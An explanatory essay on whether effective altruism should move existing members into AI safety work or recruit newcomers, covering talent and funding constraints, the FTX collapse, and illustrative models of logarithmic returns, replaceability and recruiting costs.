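# Moving effective altruists into AI safety or recruiting new people: the dispute over scarce talent

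## What is the dispute about?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then do it. It has its roots in the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give things up to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. The movement took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s, according to an AFP explainer in The Standard. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to found GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The Centre for Effective Altruism now runs conferences and supports hundreds of local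 groups, but nobody leads the movement as a whole.

Effective altruists divide their work into cause areas, the broad problems they work on or fund. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, lists the main ones as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk (chiefly pandemics) and "meta" work, which includes building the movement. AI safety is technical, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It currently gets the most emphasis, but global health and development has received much more money for many years, as Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

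Many in the movement now think AI is the most pressing of these problems, but they disagree about who should work on it. Reallocation means moving people, money or organisations already in the movement from other cause areas to AI safety. Expansion means bringing in people not yet working on any of these problems, so no cause area has to lose staff. Those who favour reallocation usually assume scarcity, meaning that the pool of able people is roughly fixed, while those who favour expansion assume abundance, meaning that the pool can grow.

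### How effective altruists compare causes

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing cause areas to decide where further money or work would do the most good. The usual test has three factors: scale, neglectedness and tractability (or solvability). Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this area and called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, devised it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into arithmetic. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation that grew up with the movement, and the quantity it wants is the good that one extra person or dollar does:

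good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate quantities cancel. Neglectedness is the easiest to quantify. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on fighting factory farming, so the proportional increase from an extra dollar is at least 3,000 times greater for factory farming than for global health. When the resource is people, the usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work.

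The formula gives marginal value, the good done by the next person or dollar added, rather than the average. The two differ because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* uses the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends treatments first to the places where malaria is most common and medicine scarcest, so later donations save fewer lives than earlier ones. The guide treats the relationship between resources and progress as roughly logarithmic. On that assumption, the gain from one more unit of resources is proportional to 1 divided by the resources already there, and a problem with ten times the resources of another of equal scale is about ten times harder to advance.

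The test does not settle much by itself, because two careful people can apply it and end up in different jobs. Its proponents acknowledge that a narrowly defined problem, such as malaria, will score higher than a broadly defined one, such as global health. They also acknowledge that scale depends on how one values animals and future generations, and that judging tractability requires guesses about the future. They add personal fit, which can matter a lot because, they write, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

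### The two positions

In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues for moving effective altruists into AI safety. She asks listeners who are saving children's lives or sparing animals from cruelty to stop and apply for AI safety jobs before Christmas, because she thinks AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She reports that organisations doing good work on the problem cannot grow because they cannot find the right people, and that substantial funding is waiting for good projects. She addresses effective altruists in particular because they have spent years working out which problems matter most, and she tells them they can return to their old causes if the world gets through this period.

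Her employer has moved in the same direction. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Outsiders may miss the post's premise that, because transformative AI is close, making the transition to it go well is the most important thing anyone can do for human health and animal welfare. On this view, a health worker who moves into AI safety is still serving the same people.

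This reasoning depends heavily on the movement being small. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* wishes the movement were bigger so that it could hedge, but thinks that with only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, it is reasonable to stake them on AI. Growing the movement to a few thousand people would weaken that argument, even if its claims about AI are correct.

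Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wants to recruit new people. In a 2026 essay he complains that effective altruism "in all its forms is still so small" and looks forward to a new generation that eclipses the Oxford founders. He doubts that comfortable, well-defined research posts will attract such people, and would rather teach them effective altruism's whole way of thinking and let them choose their own problems. People can support movement-building and still be very concerned about AI. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, by an 80,000 Hours staff member, defends movement-building because AI work needs people who are flexible and can make good decisions for themselves.

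Part of the case for expansion is that other causes still matter and the people working on them should mostly stay. A commenter on Reardon's essay describes colleagues who have doctorates, networks and jobs outside AI, many of them built up by following the movement's advice of a decade ago, and who do not plan to start from scratch. But the commenter thinks the average college student who encounters effective altruism today should work on AI-related issues. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, uses its job board to steer experienced people towards AI, while still listing junior posts in global health, partly as training for later AI work.

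### Four questions that run together

In a hypothetical case, a woman has spent twelve years managing programmes at a charity that distributes malaria medicine. She has heard Rodriguez's appeal and is thinking of applying to run operations at an AI safety organisation. Whether she should go depends on four things that people in this debate often treat as one.

**How important is AI risk relative to other causes?** Her answer will depend largely on her AI timelines, her estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). One claim is that the arrival of powerful AI makes malaria work nearly useless. Another is that AI work does more good per person. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* disputes the first claim and leaves the second open. The second, if true, gives her a reason to move, but it concerns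 the average job in each field. She is choosing between two particular jobs, so she could be right to stay even if she believes AI risk is the most important problem in the world.

**Does AI safety lack people, or something else?** A field or organisation is talent-constrained if it would gain more from the right additional people than from more money, and funding-constrained if it would gain more from more money than from more applicants. *Constraints on effective altruism*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, illustrates the terms with two organisations of ten staff each. Organisation A is talent-constrained because it has $5 million a year but has spent a year looking for someone suitable without success. Organisation B is funding-constrained because it has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and has to turn good people away.

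80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) gives a sharper definition, which applies to one kind of talent at a time. A cause is short of a kind of talent when a paid worker who has it would bring much more progress than the same salary in cash. Readers forgot that the definition was limited to specific kinds of talent, so 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* restated the limit in 2018. The later article explains that fields lack specific skills, and that some organisations have access to enough people and money but lack the management capacity to absorb them.

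So the manager needs to know which skills are missing. She may be what AI safety is looking for if it lacks people who can run a small organisation, but if it lacks research leaders, she would be one of many applicants. One commenter under Reardon's essay calls the field "hypercompetitive" already and thinks one more applicant adds very little. This view and Rodriguez's are both impressions rather than counts, and both could be accurate even though they seem to conflict, since an employer can reject hundreds of applicants and still leave a post empty. The 2018 article put typical acceptance rates at 1 to 10 per cent, so even an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would reject most applicants.

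**Can newcomers be found and trained in time?** If the AI safety organisation could hire an equally good manager from a logistics company, the malaria charity need not lose anyone. Finding such people is part of field-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people so that a field can grow. MacAskill warns that recruitment typically takes years and that reallocating labour the movement already has can be faster, which matters more the shorter one's timelines. His point is strongest for students. Mid-career professionals from outside may need little more time than the malaria manager would, and one of Rodriguez's examples is a woman with about 15 years in operations at an education company, whose switch takes nobody away from global health.

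**Are people who move productive in the new field?** In 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, Rodriguez argues that skills in operations, policy, communications and organising carry over, and that newcomers can learn what they need to know about AI. Her example is a former critical care nurse who went into an AI-related job, but one case does not show how often this works. She also concedes that AI safety organisations want people who already understand the field, and that a fair number of would-be switchers drop out once they see how much work it takes.

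Conrad, in a comment on the EA Forum, is more doubtful about grantmakers who choose which global health and animal projects to fund. They have a comparative advantage in their current work, meaning that their edge over other people is greater there than it would be elsewhere. An AI funder might do better to hire someone with years of experience at an AI non-profit. The malaria manager may be able to hire staff and manage a budget from her first week, but need longer to learn to judge which AI projects deserve funding.

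Her decision also depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the job as well. The standard illustration, in 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have performed many of them, so her true contribution is smaller than 100 lives. The article warns against taking this too far, because an employer may find no substitute at all, the next-best candidate may be much worse, and a displaced candidate may go on to do good elsewhere.

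The manager's move benefits AI safety by what she adds beyond the person who would otherwise get that job, and it harms the malaria charity by what the charity still lacks once her successor has settled in. Global health is on the whole more funding-constrained than AI safety, which suggests that successors are easier to find there. But the 2015 article on talent gaps reports GiveWell's view that logistical bottlenecks on the ground usually matter more than funding. A manager who can get medicine to remote clinics may therefore be hard to replace, even in a field that is short of money.

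### A quarrel about proportions

A manager can move into AI safety while someone else recruits two students, so the two positions are compatible at the margin. They still conflict because moving people has diminishing returns. As more people leave global health for AI safety, each additional person tends to fit the new work less well and to be a greater loss to the old work, until the next person would do as much good in either field. Advocates of reallocation think the movement is far from that point. Their opponents think it is closer, or that recruiting outsiders is a more efficient way to reach it.

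MacAskill wrote his essay as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a yearly invitation-only meeting of senior people at organisations that build the movement and related fields. He suggests that perhaps 15 per cent of effective altruists should now work mainly outside the classic cause areas, on neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems or AI-assisted coups, and that the share should rise to 30 per cent or more. Half or more should keep a later switch in mind. He rejects going "all in" and calls growth extremely valuable, but thinks better use of existing people and money matters more for now. Even 80,000 Hours' job-board announcement acknowledges that it could be wrong and directs readers to other boards that carry the missing posts.

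Money and organisations are also divided between causes, but they shift differently from people. A funder can increase two budgets at once. Another commenter under Reardon's essay notes that Coefficient Giving added $175 million to an existing $100 million for GiveWell's 2026 funding while AI dominated the movement's conversation. When an organisation changes course, it affects everyone who relied on it. The Forethought Foundation, for example, used to fund doctoral students from many disciplines to study global priorities, and its successor researches the transition to superintelligent AI.

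The 2015 article on talent gaps observes that someone can give 30 per cent of their income to a cause far more easily than 30 per cent of their working time. But the manager has one way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argues that people in every cause area should plan for a world that AI reshapes, without all of them moving into AI safety. She could stay at the malaria charity and ask which of its programmes would still make sense in such a world.

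## How did talent come to be seen as the scarce resource?

Effective altruism grew out of the question of how donors could do the most good with their money. Its most distinctive career advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, came to think that this history had distorted the movement's view of what was needed to solve the world's problems.

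### The 2015 argument

In his 2015 article on talent gaps for 80,000 Hours, Todd pointed to a selection effect. GiveWell had looked for charities that could use a lot more money, and effective altruists concluded from the ones it found that the most pressing problems mainly needed money. A writer on the EA Forum had argued that 50 to 80 per cent of the movement should earn to give in the long run, because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of people to run it and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd answered that anyone who looked instead at GiveWell itself, or at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, would reach the opposite conclusion, because both had enough money and wanted people.

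AI safety was one of Todd's main examples. Two academic centres had just raised large grants for safety research but risked leaving some of the posts empty. Elon Musk had given $10 million, and Coefficient Giving had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the good proposals that remained. Todd knew of other wealthy funders who wanted to pay for this research but doubted that enough people could do it. He didn't expect higher salaries to help much, since the skills take years to acquire and few people were interested.

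In a footnote that he marked as especially uncertain, he offered a more general reason why money might not buy talent. A donor can check whether a charity has handed out malaria nets much more easily than whether a computer scientist who doesn't care about the risks of AI is doing useful research on them. Donors therefore look for people who share their values, and when they run out of them, they must either give up on work that is hard to monitor or pay a great deal more for it. This argument comes close to the scarcity assumption, but it implies a small pool of talent only while recruits have to share the movement's outlook.

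Todd also expected the imbalance to get worse. He forecast that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, and that Coefficient Giving would go from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase direct work as quickly. He was right about Coefficient Giving, which reached $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017. The tenfold forecast looks too optimistic, since in 2021 he had the impression that giving through several of the smaller channels had more than doubled in five years.

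He saw factory farming as the main exception, because groups campaigning against it had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to hire them.

### What applicants found

Many people took away a simpler message, that organisations were desperate for good staff and a capable person would soon find a job. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an EA Forum post from early 2019, describes one such person's job search. The pseudonymous writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. In twelve months the writer applied for 20 positions in grantmaking, movement-building and longtermist work (work to protect the long-run future), spent seven to eight weeks of full-time effort on the applications, and received no offer. Employers paid for that time in four of the 20 cases. The writer felt that the movement had first said it desperately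 needed people and then explained that it meant other, more capable people.

This is the experience of one person, who did not apply for jobs in global health or animal welfare. A commenter who had also spent 2018 looking for work put about 100 hours into applications and won a place on a research programme that had rejected the writer. Still, the writer seems to have reached the last round for five of the jobs, which looks more like losing narrowly to other strong candidates than being unsuitable. The writer also knew several people with similar records who had each applied for at least five jobs and got none.

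One of the 20 applications was for a research analyst post at Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser describes the employer's side of its 2018 hiring round in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. He reports that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's mission. It invited 17 to a three-month paid trial, ran the trial with 12, and hired five people in all. Staff usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show the trialists, and Muehlhauser thought proper training materials could take years to complete. He suspected that several of the people it turned away could do excellent work there in future. But he also thought three of the five hires might well not have applied without personal encouragement, which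 gave the organisation a reason to seek out candidates despite having many strong applicants.

80,000 Hours had already tried to correct the impression it had given about talent gaps, but its clarification came out on 12 November 2018, too late to help anyone who had spent that year applying. It explained that talent gaps often arise because the work needs very specific skills, so a gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help. For AI, it listed needs that few new graduates could meet: machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood safety, operations staff who could run a non-profit of under 50 people, researchers who could clarify confused questions of strategy, and people with the experience to hold influential government posts.

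The clarification also explained why employers don't simply pay more. Suppose an organisation has ten equally paid staff and must raise its salary by 10 per cent to attract an eleventh. If it gives everyone the same rise, as fairness may require, the ten rises add up to one full salary. With the newcomer's own pay, hiring one more person costs about twice the old salary. The article gave a reason, too, not to read too much into surveys in which organisations put a very high price on keeping a recent hire. Keeping someone avoids the expense and risk of a hiring round, so an organisation can value its staff highly and still gain little from advertising for more.

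### Three shortages under one name

*EA is vetting-constrained*, an EA Forum post from March 2019, suggested that money and able people were both available but nobody had time to match them. It estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use the money and employ the rejected applicants if grantmakers had the staff to assess those organisations. One start-up had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision several times and said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

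Grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. The manager of a fund for movement-building projects had received fewer applications than expected and had spare time to vet them. The fund supported roughly a quarter of the applications, and about half were clearly not good enough. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought funders had already taken the easy opportunities, and that the remaining projects needed advice, a change of direction or a stronger team as well as a funding decision. Another commenter thought the tightest constraint was the time of the senior experts whom funders consult, in which case hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect.

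In a conversation published as *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd placed these complaints in a three-stage history. Around 2012 the movement needed money. Staff at 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year when they started, so an extra $100,000 could have paid four of them. Then large donors arrived, and the movement needed talented people willing to work on whatever seemed most pressing. By 2020 it needed specialists, and organisations able to find, train and manage everyone else. Todd thought a new graduate without particular skills might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016. He recommended dropping the phrase "talent constraint".

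Todd's last stage combines two distinct problems. By then, people had used "talent-constrained" to mean at least three things: too few applicants, too few applicants with one particular skill, and too little capacity to assess and manage applicants. Each shortage calls for a different remedy. Recruiting students helps when there are too few applicants, but it does little in the short run for a field that lacks experienced machine learning researchers. If managers are short of time, it leaves more applicants waiting. Moving people from other causes has the same limits.

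It can be hard to tell from outside which shortage an employer has. Muehlhauser attributed the small number of hires in 2018 to Coefficient Giving's weak capacity to assess and use people. Todd thought that in the same round it was short of researchers who could start useful work at once, because a foundation with billions of dollars could have afforded to hire more than five people. The two explanations are compatible, since an organisation that trains people well has less need of recruits who are ready on the first day.

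### The funding overhang and the fall of FTX

In July 2021 Todd tried to measure how the balance between money and people had changed. He called the figures extremely rough and had estimated most of them off the top of his head.

| | Todd's estimate | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed to effective altruism | $46 billion | 37% a year since 2015 |
| Money given away each year | $420 million | 21% a year since 2015 |
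| Active members | 7,400 | 10–20% a year, 2018–2020 |
| Committed members | 2,600 | 10–20% a year, 2018–2020 |

Money had grown faster than membership, and he inferred a growing "funding overhang", an excess of funds over the people available to use them. His illustration, with inputs he called "semi-made-up", supposes that donors can spend 2 per cent of their capital every year indefinitely and that they employ 30 per cent of members at $100,000 each:

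yearly overhang = (2% × committed money) − (30% × members × $100,000)

With $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, the overhang is $200 million minus $75 million, or $125 million a year. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, it is $1 billion minus $225 million, or $775 million a year. The number of people triples, while the overhang grows about sixfold. But the calculation subtracts only members' salaries. It leaves out malaria nets, outside academics and everything else donors pay for, so it overstates the overhang.

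Even at this high point, jobs were hard to get. Todd counted about 40 suitable vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board over two months, or perhaps 240 a year, compared with about 1,000 early-career members looking for such work. He most wanted people who could think up large projects, run them or judge which ones to fund. He would typically have preferred one more such person to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million.

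But he thought the pool could grow. He considered it more achievable to go from about 5,000 committed members to 50,000 than to multiply the money by ten, because only about a tenth of American graduates had heard of effective altruism. He warned that this growth could easily take 20 years. So someone can believe that people are scarcer than money and still favour expansion, provided there is time for it.

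About $39 billion of the $46 billion came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had chosen his career in order to give. Todd cautioned in 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value. 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022) put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in May 2022. By August the estimate in Vox was $12.8 billion, but effective altruists were still complaining that they had too much money and too few good ways to spend it.

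Todd had given up the term "funding overhang" by then. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) prefers the term "bar", meaning the level of cost-effectiveness a project must reach to deserve support. Extra money lowers the bar but never becomes useless. GiveWell's bar, for example, dropped from roughly 10 times the value of giving cash to poor people in 2015 to 7 times in 2021, then rose to 8 in 2022 as markets fell. Vaidehi Agarwalla commented that 80,000 Hours had a habit of popularising a simple idea and later telling people they had taken it too far, citing earning to give and talent gaps as earlier cases. Todd accepted that there was some truth in this and considered earning to give the most damaging example.

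Cotton-Barratt (2022) defended the term in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*. He described a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money available to fund them. If the flow of money is much larger than the flow of people, an extra dollar may get almost no additional work done this year, but it can still be valuable later.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and US prosecutors later charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. According to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), FTX's Future Fund, which had opened that February, had already given more than $190 million, and people expected it to supply up to 40 per cent of the year's longtermist grants. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had promised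 (Fortune, 2022).

Most of what the movement lost was money it had expected but not yet received. Coefficient Giving paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding, and later estimated that about 45 per cent of its recent longtermist grants would have fallen below the new bar. It expected no immediate change to its global health work, which FTX had done little to fund. Early in 2023 Todd estimated that the movement's capital had shrunk to about a third of its earlier size, and that an extra dollar was worth about twice as much as the previous summer. People's skills had not changed in those months, so part of what people had called a shortage of talent reflected the wealth of two groups of donors.

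80,000 Hours (2023) took founding a new project off its list of priority career paths, partly because there was less money and partly because many people had recently started projects, so another was likely to add less.

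## When does moving a person do more good than recruiting one?

If a recruit and someone from another cause would do the same work equally well, bringing in the recruit does more good, because the other cause loses nobody. Moving people can still be the better policy if they are easier to find or better at the work, or if their old cause can spare them. Whether it can spare them depends on how quickly returns fall as a cause gains staff.

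### Why returns might be logarithmic

People usually assume that each doubling of a cause's resources adds the same benefit, which makes returns logarithmic. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that this is roughly true of any area made up of many dissimilar, one-off problems, such as a research field or a set of lobbying campaigns.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that problems vary enormously in difficulty, and that their difficulty has little to do with their value. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a year of work each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first batch takes 10 years of work, the next 100 and the last 1,000. Each batch does the same amount of good but takes ten times as much work as the one before. He finds much the same pattern whether researchers always choose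 the best problem or know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, though in the second case returns can fall more slowly. He excludes fields in which one discovery dwarfs the rest.

The evidence for logarithmic returns is mostly indirect. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady rate. In 1978 Nicholas Rescher observed this pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising spending, though he admits that drug research may have slowed for other reasons too. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) similarly reports that the number of publications grows much faster than knowledge.

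80,000 Hours makes the same assumption when it scores solvability by asking what fraction of a problem people would solve if they doubled the effort going into it.

### A model with two causes

A simple model turns this into a comparison between moving and recruiting. All its numbers are illustrative. The total value of everyone's work is the sum, over all causes, of

w × ln(n)

where n is the number of people working on a cause and w is its weight, the value of a given proportional increase in its workforce. The weight combines scale and solvability, while neglectedness comes in through n. One more worker adds about w/n.

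Moving a person from a cause with a lower w/n to one with a higher w/n increases the total. The gains stop when w/n is the same in every cause, which happens when each cause's share of the people equals its share of the weights. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination within a community, recommends allocating people this way.

Suppose a movement has 1,000 people, 300 in AI safety and 700 elsewhere, and gives the two groups equal weights of 0.5. The best split is 500 and 500, so 200 people should move. The gain is

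0.5 × ln(500/300) + 0.5 × ln(500/700) = 0.255 − 0.168 = 0.087

To get the same gain from recruitment, AI safety would need r new people, where

0.5 × ln((300 + r)/300) = 0.087

which gives r = 57. Moving 200 people does as much good as finding 57 new ones.

Now give AI safety a weight of 0.8 and everything else 0.2. The best split becomes 800 and 200, so 500 people should move, and the gain is

0.8 × ln(800/300) + 0.2 × ln(200/700) = 0.785 − 0.251 = 0.534

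This is worth about 285 recruits, five times as many as before, with no change in people's abilities or the movement's size. The weights matter because they determine how much the other causes lose. With equal weights, the first person to move adds 0.5/300 to AI safety and takes 0.5/700 from the other causes, so the move is worth 57 per cent as much as a recruit. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is worth 89 per cent as much. Either way, each later move is worth less, and the last is worth almost nothing. If AI safety's weight were 0.3, the existing split would already be the best.

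Growth across the whole movement can match the gain from reallocation. Because the weights add up to 1, expanding both groups by 9 per cent does as much good as the best reallocation under equal weights, and expanding both by 71 per cent does as much as the best reallocation under weights of 0.8 and 0.2. At the growth rate of 10 to 20 per cent a year that Todd estimated for 2018 to 2020, the movement would take less than a year to grow by 9 per cent and about three to six years to grow by 71 per cent. Reallocation is also a one-off gain, since the people who have moved can't move again, whereas growth can continue.

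### How good the mover must be

People rarely work as well in a new field as in one they know. Let p be a mover's productivity in AI safety as a fraction of their productivity in the old job. Under equal weights, the first move pays only if

p × 0.5/300 > 0.5/700

so p must be at least 300/700, or 43 per cent. If the first hundred movers are fully productive, the threshold for the next one is 400/600, or 67 per cent, and it reaches 100 per cent at the even split. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first mover needs to be only 11 per cent as productive.

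Applying one level of productivity to all the movers shows how fragile the gain is under equal weights:

| AI safety's weight | Movers' productivity | Best number to move | Equivalent in fully productive recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 200 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 500 | 285 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 460 | 141 |

If movers are 60 per cent as productive and the weights are equal, moving a hundred people does as much good as adding nine good recruits. With the higher weight for AI safety, the same loss of productivity halves the gain, but the case for moving hundreds of people is still strong.

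Where the movers come from also matters. Suppose the 700 people outside AI safety are 500 in global health and 200 in animal welfare, each cause with a weight of 0.25. The first person to leave global health must be at least 30 per cent as productive in AI safety, but the first to leave animal welfare must be at least 75 per cent as productive, because animal welfare has fewer people. A general appeal to effective altruists could easily draw people from the cause where their loss does more harm.

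### Comparative advantage

These thresholds treat everyone in a cause as equally good at the old job. Once people differ, the right person to move may be someone who isn't especially good at AI safety. The example in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* has two people and two roles:

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

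If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it. But suppose a second person in either role would add nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, they produce 8 units, compared with 6 if they swap. Dave should therefore do research, even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach than at research. Research is his comparative advantage because he gives up 3 units by moving there from outreach, while she would give up 5.

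Someone comparing AI safety with malaria work therefore needs to know who else might do each job. Being good at AI safety is a weaker reason to move if even fewer people could match them in global health. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, a doctor who decided to work on biological risks partly because few other researchers in the community had medical training. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* goes further and argues that effective altruists should put personal fit first, even if it leads them to a cause they don't consider a top priority.

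This reasoning works only if other people adjust their plans in response. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research. 80,000 Hours thinks the community is at least somewhat responsive, but admits that comparative advantage is hard to assess because it depends on everyone else's options. It recommends starting with the job in which one would do the most good if nobody else changed plans, then adjusting for what one learns from hiring managers and surveys of scarce skills.

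*Doing good together* also offers a rough ideal for the whole community, assuming that everybody agrees about priorities and every area has similar room for more people. About 40 per cent would work in the most effective area, 23 per cent in the next one or two, 12 per cent on research into priorities, 15 per cent on exploring neglected areas and 10 per cent where success is likely. 80,000 Hours warns that each figure could easily shift by 10 points. In the example with 1,000 people, putting 40 per cent in AI safety would mean moving 100 people, fewer than the best number in the model under either set of weights. The guide gives reasons for spreading people across areas that the model doesn't include, such as learning about new areas and earning a reputation for concrete success.

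### Who else would have taken the job?

The model adds one person to AI safety whenever somebody moves there. In practice the mover may take a job that another applicant would have filled. 80,000 Hours sets out the accounting with two people, Amy and Bob, who both want the same job:

Amy's impact = value of the job − the part that would have happened anyway + value of what Bob does instead

When people estimate how much good someone does by taking a job, they often subtract the good a replacement would have done in it but forget to add the good that replacement does elsewhere. If no one else would have taken the job, both corrections are zero and the person who took it gets full credit.

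Suppose Amy leaves global health for an AI safety job, where she does 1 unit of work a year. Bob would have done 0.7 in the same job. If Bob finds another AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty and is just as productive there, the field gains a full unit from Amy's move. If he leaves the field, it gains 0.3. That is below the 43 per cent threshold, so under equal weights her move does more harm than good, unless her old employer can find a decent replacement. A new recruit in her position would also add only 0.3, but would leave no gap in global health.

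In the 2020 conversation with Koehler and colleagues, Todd said it would not be surprising if the best candidate for a job had twice the impact of the next one. On that guess, replaceability would at worst halve the value of taking the job. He thought this loss was small compared with the uncertainty about which organisations do the most good. But he accepted that the loss is larger when organisations can't absorb more staff, because a displaced applicant may then have nowhere useful to go.

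### What recruiting costs

Finding recruits takes time that people could spend on other work. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives the simplest argument for recruiting. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on a problem for life almost doubles their lifetime impact. She adds that this depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade people of similar talent.

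A year spent recruiting is better than a year of direct work if

recruits gained × years each works × relative productivity > 1

Only people who would not otherwise have joined count as recruits. If a recruiter gains one every two years, and each stays for four years and is 60 per cent as productive as the recruiter would have been, a year of recruiting produces 0.5 × 4 × 0.6 = 1.2 years of work at the recruiter's level. That is only slightly more than the year of work the recruiter gave up. If the recruits had only three useful years, because they left early or powerful AI arrived first, the result would be 0.9.

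Someone could spend the same year persuading existing effective altruists to switch. If a typical AI safety worker counts as 1, a newcomer who is 60 per cent as productive is worth 0.6. Under equal weights, a fully productive person from another cause is worth 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, so neither option is clearly better. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that person is worth 0.89, about 50 per cent more than the newcomer. If the person who switches is also only 60 per cent as productive, they are worth just 0.17 under equal weights, and it would take three or four such people to match one newcomer.

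BlueDot Impact, a well-known programme that has run AI safety courses since 2021, seems to be comfortably above the recruiting threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it has reached more than 7,000 people with a team of seven, and nearly 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full time. If the courses made each of those people about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, that would be nearly 100 extra careers. Even if all seven staff had worked for five full years, BlueDot would have gained nearly three recruits per staff-year, compared with 0.5 in the example. With the same four years and 60 per cent productivity, the courses would need to be responsible for only about 1.5 per cent of those careers to break even.

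But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and BlueDot's success is weak evidence of what an average new recruiter would achieve. Several programmes may also claim credit for the same career. 80,000 Hours gives an example of how this can mislead funders. One organisation does research, another promotes it, and together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. Each can truthfully claim the whole $10 and ask for $6 to cover its costs, so donors spend $12 to raise $10. A course and a student group that both helped to recruit the same researcher could likewise each claim full credit, so funders should compare the combined cost with the combined result.

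Recruits also leave other work behind. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* asked why someone with a decade of experience feeding the homeless should work on AI safety. The model assigns a value of zero to a recruit's previous work, which is fair for many people but not for this one. Leaving a good charity creates the same kind of gap whether the charity is inside or outside the movement.

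### Where the model breaks down

The most serious simplification is to treat workers as interchangeable. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* attributes about 91 per cent of knowledge to 9 per cent of scientific output. If AI safety is similar, a few exceptional people matter more than the number who move, and 80,000 Hours thinks talent in the field is very unevenly spread. Different roles also depend on one another. An appendix to the comparative advantage article gives an example in which value equals research multiplied by outreach. Increasing both by half multiplies the total by 2.25, while doubling research alone only doubles it. Two hundred new researchers without managers would add much less than the logarithm implies.

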